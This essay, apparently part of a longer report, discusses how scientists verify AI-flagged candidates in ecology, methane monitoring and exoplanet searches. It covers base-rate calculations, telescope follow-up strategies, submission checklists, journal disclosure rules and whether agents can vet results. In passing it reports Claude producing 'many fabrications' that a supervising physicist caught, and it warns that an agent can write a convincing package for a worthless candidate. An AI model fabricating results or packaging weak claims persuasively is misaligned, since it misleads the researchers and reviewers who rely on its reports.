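Experts can check photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes, by looking for distinctive markings and comparing frames from the same visit. A tail or ear hidden in one frame may be visible in the next. Animals are harder to identify in night pictures because infrared cameras do not show colour. A second expert should identify the animal without seeing the classifier's label or the first expert's answer. To find out which animals the classifier missed, experts also need to check a random sample of the pictures it marked as empty.

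### Why a rare species needs stronger evidence

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false detections when the species is rare. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 recordings contain the species. The classifier flags 95 percent of the recordings with the species (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
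| Species present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Species absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged recordings, about 16 percent, contain the species. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any prevalence q, the share of recordings that contain the species:

P(present | flagged) = sensitivity × q / (sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q))

With the same classifier, 68 percent of flagged recordings would be correct if the species were in 10 percent of recordings, but only about 2 percent would be correct if it were in 0.1 percent. For 90 percent of flagged recordings to be correct when the species is in 1 percent of recordings, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9 percent.

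If a second, independent check has the same sensitivity and specificity and also flags the recording, the probability rises from 16 to 78 percent. A third raises it to almost 99 percent. But if another bird is imitating the rare one, three experts who hear the same clip may all make the same mistake. A photograph, or a feather whose DNA can identify the species, would be much better evidence than another opinion on the recording.

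The same calculation explains why MARS needs analysts. Its 200 test images contained 311 plumes, and about one in eight of the classifier's flags was correct. In regular use, analysts verified only 1,990 plumes in 15,968 EMIT images. At the test's rate of about 7.5 false alarms per image, there would be about 60 false alarms for every verified plume. The team did not report false alarms for all those images, so the real ratio may be quite different, but the test's one-in-eight rate can't be assumed to hold in regular use.

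Prior knowledge can remove many of these errors, but relying on it means missing some discoveries. The savanna study's location model deletes species that are unlikely at a site, which would include a bird that had recently moved into the area. Methane analysts tend to reject a plume in a wilderness with no visible equipment, although the NASA team notes that a pipeline leak or new construction sometimes causes one. Putting such detections in a separate list and asking for stronger evidence is safer than deleting them.

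### What others can check later

| | Earthquake | Methane plume | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone observe it again? | No, though aftershocks may follow | Yes, while the leak lasts | Often, if the animal stays nearby |
| What evidence remains? | Recordings from many stations; damage or broken ground after a large earthquake | The satellite image; sometimes a faulty valve or an unlit flare | The recording or photograph; sometimes hair, feathers or droppings |
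| Who holds the reference labels? | The agency that runs the station network | Analysts at UNEP, NASA and similar organisations | Experts on the local species |
| What does a false report cost? | Wrong estimates of how often earthquakes occur | Analysts' time, a wasted inspection, less trust in later alerts | A wrong species record, and possibly conservation work in the wrong place |

Access to the reference labels affects who can repeat these tests. Liao and Lee used an archive of manual picks that is not public, so outsiders cannot rebuild their tests from the original material. The MARS team has published its labelled images, classifiers and code, so anyone can rerun the classifier and dispute a label. For wildlife recordings, the main obstacle is the experts' time, because each new habitat or recorder may need its own labelled clips, and a classifier cannot label them without repeating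 its own mistakes.

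## Choosing which candidates to check

Astronomers, like ecologists, are short of experts' time, and they are also short of telescope time. Finding candidates has become cheap. The *Infinity Machine* agent searched about 17,000 stars at a cost of 58 dollars. But confirming one planet can take observations on several nights with a large telescope, so somebody has to decide which candidates to observe.

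### Ten thousand candidates and one confirmed planet

The imbalance also arises without agents. *The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) searched 83.7 million TESS light curves using a fixed search program and classifiers, but no agent. The faintest stars were about 10,000 times too faint to see with the naked eye. Automatic checks reduced the signals to about 50,000, which people then inspected by eye. The final list has 11,554 candidates, of which 10,091 are new and show more than one transit.

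The paper confirms one of them, a planet around the star TIC 183374187. Seven measurements on six nights show the star's velocity swinging by 74 ± 25 metres per second, which implies a planet with about half of Jupiter's mass. The swing is only three times its uncertainty, below the five times that Roth and colleagues themselves recommend for a reliable confirmation. But a companion star on the same orbit would cause a swing of kilometres per second, and models with a blended eclipsing binary fit the data worse. The planet is probably real, although its mass is uncertain.

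Inspecting 50,000 signals at the pace of the TESS team's group sessions would take at least 6,000 person-hours, or more than three years of one person's working time. Roth and colleagues had at least one person look at each candidate, but they say that a very thorough inspection was not feasible and that the list may contain more eclipsing binaries than usual. They publish the diagnostic plots for every candidate and urge astronomers to check them before using a telescope.

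They did not measure how many of the new candidates are false, but known TESS candidates that astronomers have since confirmed or ruled out give a rough idea of how well the selection works. Of those it kept, 169 are planets and 76 are false positives, so 69 percent are real. Of those it could have kept but discarded, 86 are planets and 166 are false positives, so 34 percent are real. The selection clearly favours planets, but it discarded about a third of the confirmed ones. The share of real planets is probably lower among the new candidates, because the known ones are mostly brighter and had already passed the TESS team's vetting.

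Agents let many more people make such lists. Infobae's *Así usaron Claude para hallar un posible planeta enano* (2026) reports that Mario Jurić welcomed the half-dozen amateurs who had contacted him in one week, because a search that once required an expert programmer now requires an idea and some knowledge of what to look for. If amateurs kept contacting him at that rate for a year and each find took him two hours to check, he would spend about 600 hours checking.

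Michelle Kunimoto is more worried about the influx of papers with low-quality candidates. According to UA.News, she warned that the people writing them do not always understand the algorithms or know how to verify the conclusions. Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol (2026) for *The Last Astronomers* that submissions had surged since language models became popular and that reviewers were harder to find. Submissions from established astronomers have mostly levelled off, but those from outside the field keep growing. Vishniac fears that editors will have to resort to "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping".

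### Fifty observations for a thousand candidates

Suppose an observatory receives 1,000 candidates, 10 percent of them real, and has 50 slots for follow-up. The 10 percent rate is only moderately pessimistic. NASA's *Planet Patrollers Turn In 144 Imposter Planets* reports that one study's lead author, who worked with volunteer vetters, expected five false positives for every true planet candidate in the full TESS images, which would make about 17 percent real before vetting.

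Filling the 50 slots at random would select about 5 real objects, give or take 2. A ranking good enough that half of the selected candidates were real would select 25. The table also shows two variations.

| How the observatory uses 50 slots | Real objects observed in full | False candidates observed in full | Real objects not observed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 5 | 45 | 95 |
| 50 from the top of the ranking | 25 | 25 | 75 |
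| 40 from the ranking, 10 at random | 21 | 29 | 79 |
| Quick checks of the top 100, then 40 full observations | 35 | 5 | 65 |

The last row assumes that 40 of the top 100 are real, that one slot is long enough for ten quick checks, and that quick checks expose 90 percent of false candidates. Checking all 100 then takes ten slots and removes 54 of the 60 false candidates. The other 40 slots are enough to observe 40 of the 46 remaining candidates, and about 35 of those 40 are real.

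Quick checks can save a lot of telescope time. For a Jupiter-mass planet on a ten-day orbit around a 16th-magnitude Sun-like star, Roth and colleagues estimate that one useful velocity measurement takes about 0.8 hours. Two rough measurements that would expose most eclipsing binaries need only about 2 seconds of exposure. Doing this for all 11,143 candidates with repeated transits would take about 11 hours of exposure, which is a strict lower limit because pointing the telescope takes much longer than the exposure. At ten minutes a visit, two visits per candidate would take about 3,700 hours, or a year of ten-hour nights, so the candidates need to be ranked even for the quick check.

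An agent's confidence is a poor basis for choosing which candidates to check. It may be highest for the false positives that the agent most often accepts, such as blended eclipsing binaries. Confidence scores from different people's agents are also not comparable. If twenty amateurs each submit a candidate with 95 percent confidence, the observatory learns very little about which to observe first. It would do better to run the same set of tests on all of them.

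Selection can also exclude unusual objects. *Can LLMs actually discover something new in astronomy?*, an astronomer's blog post, describes a test in which Claude searched 1.49 million sources for a rare kind of binary, in which one star draws gas from the other. Claude's first selection used sensible standard cuts and missed the target. After eight rounds, with one-sentence hints from the astronomer when Claude got stuck, the target ranked third on a list of 223. The astronomer knew what the search should find, but in a real search nobody would have known that the first list was missing anything.

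In the example, giving ten slots to randomly chosen candidates means finding about four fewer real objects. This is probably worthwhile, as in a supernova survey, because the random checks help estimate how many real objects the ranking misses. One season would reveal little, since finding no real objects in ten draws is compatible with up to 26 percent of the remaining candidates being real. Over ten seasons, 100 draws would give a useful estimate.

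### What to submit with a candidate

A good submission lets the receiving team quickly find the most likely error. Each item is in the table because it can expose a particular mistake.

| Item | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Identifiers and hashes of the data files | The agent analysed another star, or mixed old and new versions of the data |
| Code that runs, with its software environment | A bug produced the signal or its period |
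| Search log with the number of attempts | The signal is the luckiest of many that the report leaves out |
| Rejected explanations, with the test that ruled out each one | Nobody tested for an eclipsing binary, or the test was too weak |
| Injection tests of the final version | The processing loses real signals or changes their depth |
| Dated prediction | The signal was a coincidence and does not return |
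| Statement of what the AI did | The "second opinion" came from the same model, or no person checked a crucial step |
| Named responsible person | Nobody can explain the result, or withdraw it if it is wrong |

Trend removal in the T16 light curves typically makes a planet's measured radius about 10 percent too small. Injecting artificial transits of known depth would reveal such a shift in an amateur's pipeline too, so these tests matter even when the planet is real.

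Some items need adapting. A supernova will not explode again, so instead of predicting a repeat, its finder would give the last image from before it appeared. For an object in the Solar System, the finder would predict its position on a future night.

It makes sense to let people write "not done" beside an item, and to give priority to candidates with fewer gaps. Requiring every item would be too strict, because it would exclude the catalogue by Roth and colleagues. They ran no full injection test, because repeating the search on injected signals would probably have taken more computing than the original search, which lasted about six months.

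An agent can also write a convincing package for a worthless candidate, so the receiving team needs to test part of the package before an expert reads the rest. A fixed program could download the listed files, compare their hashes, run the code and check whether it reproduces the stated period. The program would return broken submissions to their senders while taking almost none of the expert's time, but passing these checks wouldn't show that a candidate is real.

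### What registries, journals and observatories ask for

Registries such as the Minor Planet Center and the Transient Name Server mostly collect information about the object. Roth and colleagues are submitting their candidates to ExoFOP with transit parameters and uncertainties. These entries help others observe the object again, but they do not show how many attempts preceded the discovery or what an agent decided along the way. This omission matters a great deal for a single faint planet candidate but hardly matters for an asteroid, because a false orbit soon fails to match new observations.

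Journals ask more about the AI. Ciuca (2026) summarised their guidelines in slides for a July talk. Authors remain fully responsible for every claim, number and citation, and must state which tool and version they used and what they used it for. *Science* also asks for the prompts. *Science* and the American Physical Society bar authors from using generative tools to create or alter scientific images. These rules cover the last two items in the package well, but an honest author could comply with a one-sentence disclosure that names the model and leaves out the failed searches.

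Enforcement of disclosure is also weak. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that disclosure is voluntary in practice and impossible to police. They suggest that papers made with agents could come with a machine-readable provenance record and a workflow that others can run. Journals sometimes do act. Sokol describes a 20-year-old in Chennai who said his automated pipeline had conceived, carried out and written a study of a distant radio source. By his account, an American Astronomical Society journal accepted the paper in March 2026 and later rejected it because he had not disclosed the nature of the AI's involvement.

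Observatories traditionally ask applicants why a target is worth observing and whether the telescope can observe it. An applicant whose candidate came from an agent could answer both questions well without mentioning that it was one of 500. It would help a committee more to ask for the search log and the strongest remaining alternative explanation than for a longer scientific case.

### Should agents do the checking?

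If agents produce more candidates than people can check, agents might also do the checking. Jimenez and colleagues argue that systems of several agents can expand science's capacity to test hypotheses as well as generate them. In their design, one agent proposes a model, a critic looks for inconsistencies, another agent tests the model's predictions against data, and a controller coordinates them. They also want journals to try automated checks of code, data, statistics and citations, so that human referees can concentrate on conceptual judgement.

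Jimenez and colleagues' main example is Denario, which some of them helped to build. It identified the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect. This is a real achievement, but mathematicians can check it by algebra, unlike a claimed planet. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that current AI systems, used in isolation, do not reliably falsify what they generate. They also warn that agents trained on the same texts may converge on the same methods.

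Simple checks, such as separating real changes in the sky from image faults, are easier to delegate. In a study led by the University of Oxford and Google Cloud, Google's Gemini model did this with about 93 percent accuracy after seeing 15 examples per survey. It also gave each alert a priority score and a short explanation (University of Oxford, *AI breakthrough helps astronomers spot cosmic events*, 2025). The specialised classifiers that surveys already use exceed 99 percent, but Gemini is quicker to set up for a new survey. Its explanation also gives a person something to dispute, even if it does not describe the real cause of the label.

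Others hold that verification is the bottleneck and that only people can relieve it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that language models cannot reliably establish that a scientific result is valid, so expert review remains essential. Because valid results are rare in hard problems, an automatic filter should above all avoid discarding them. Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, calls language models "text-interpolators" and objects to confusing them with scientists. His paper is about the purpose of astrophysics, not vetting, but it suggests why he would not leave the final judgement to a model.

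Sokol's interviews contain evidence for both sides. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude closely enough to catch its many fabrications, and in two weeks had a publishable paper that he said would normally take a year. Cecilia Garraffo, at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, asked Claude to solve a hard problem about black holes and got an impressive-looking paper that only restated known ideas. An expert caught the problem in both cases, but the cosmologist Minas Karamanis worries about where such experts will come from, because students develop their judgement by doing the routine work that agents now take over.

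Making an automatic filter stricter may not help much. In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality* (2026), a language model proposed rules and a program screened them at three levels of strictness, the highest of which included a worst-case stress test. The researchers fixed their criteria in advance and scored the selected rule on held-out data. Stricter screening did not improve the result in either of the two domains tested. A later look at the data suggested that the mix of proposals mattered more. Neither the rules nor the scoring resembled planet vetting, so this is only a reason not to assume that more checks lead to better discoveries.

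The dispute is only over whether an agent can judge which explanations remain open and which candidates deserve telescope time. Software can rerun code and compare files with their hashes, and reasoning cannot replace a new spectrum. Benchmarks such as *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can replicate astrophysics papers, do not settle the dispute, because a paper's results can be replicated and still be wrong.

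The T16 catalogue would make a good test. Astronomers could draw 300 of its new candidates at random, have agents and experienced vetters judge them separately, and record both sets of verdicts before any observation. They would then observe all 300 with a telescope, including those that both the agents and the vetters rejected. No model could have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them yet. Two ten-minute visits to each star would take about 100 hours in total, and the ambiguous cases would need sharper images or more spectra. The sample would also give the catalogue's false-positive rate to within about 6 percentage points.

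The trial would strongly support delegation if the agents lost no more real planets than the vetters did, passed no more binaries, and did equally well on unusual systems. The case for delegation would be weaker if the agents' mistakes clustered, for example if they all passed the same kind of blend. The trial should also count the hours people spend correcting the agents, because an agent that saves ten minutes of vetting but needs fifteen minutes of supervision makes the bottleneck worse.

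### Who gets the credit, and who answers for the result

A discovery may now involve an amateur who had the idea, a model that wrote the code, and professionals who confirmed the object. Jimenez and colleagues report an emerging consensus among publishers that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot be held accountable for the work. They suggest extending schemes such as CRediT, which lists what each contributor did, so that a paper can describe an agent's contribution without making the agent morally or legally responsible.

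It seems fair to credit each person for the part of the work they could defend under questioning, so the amateur gets credit for finding the candidate and the professionals for confirming it. A dated public deposit can establish who found the candidate first, which removes one reason to announce it as a discovery too early. The professionals are responsible for their own observations, but confirming the object does not make them responsible for the amateur's claim about how unlikely the signal was.

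Developers of older software can easily go uncredited. Matthew Holman suspects that Claude used his open-source tools to find the distant object. If it did, any paper about the object should cite them, even if the amateurs never knew the tools were involved. Infobae quotes his view that Claude is particularly good at combining established methods. The agent's log may not show whether Claude used the tools, because a list of imported packages would miss an algorithm that the model rewrote from memory.

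The hardest case is an amateur who can't explain the method. Naming that person as responsible meets a formal requirement, but it doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know why the code removed a particular trend. The amateur could bring in a collaborator who understands the analysis and is willing to take responsibility for it. Otherwise, the candidate can still go on a public list with its data and prediction, but the finder should claim only what they can defend.
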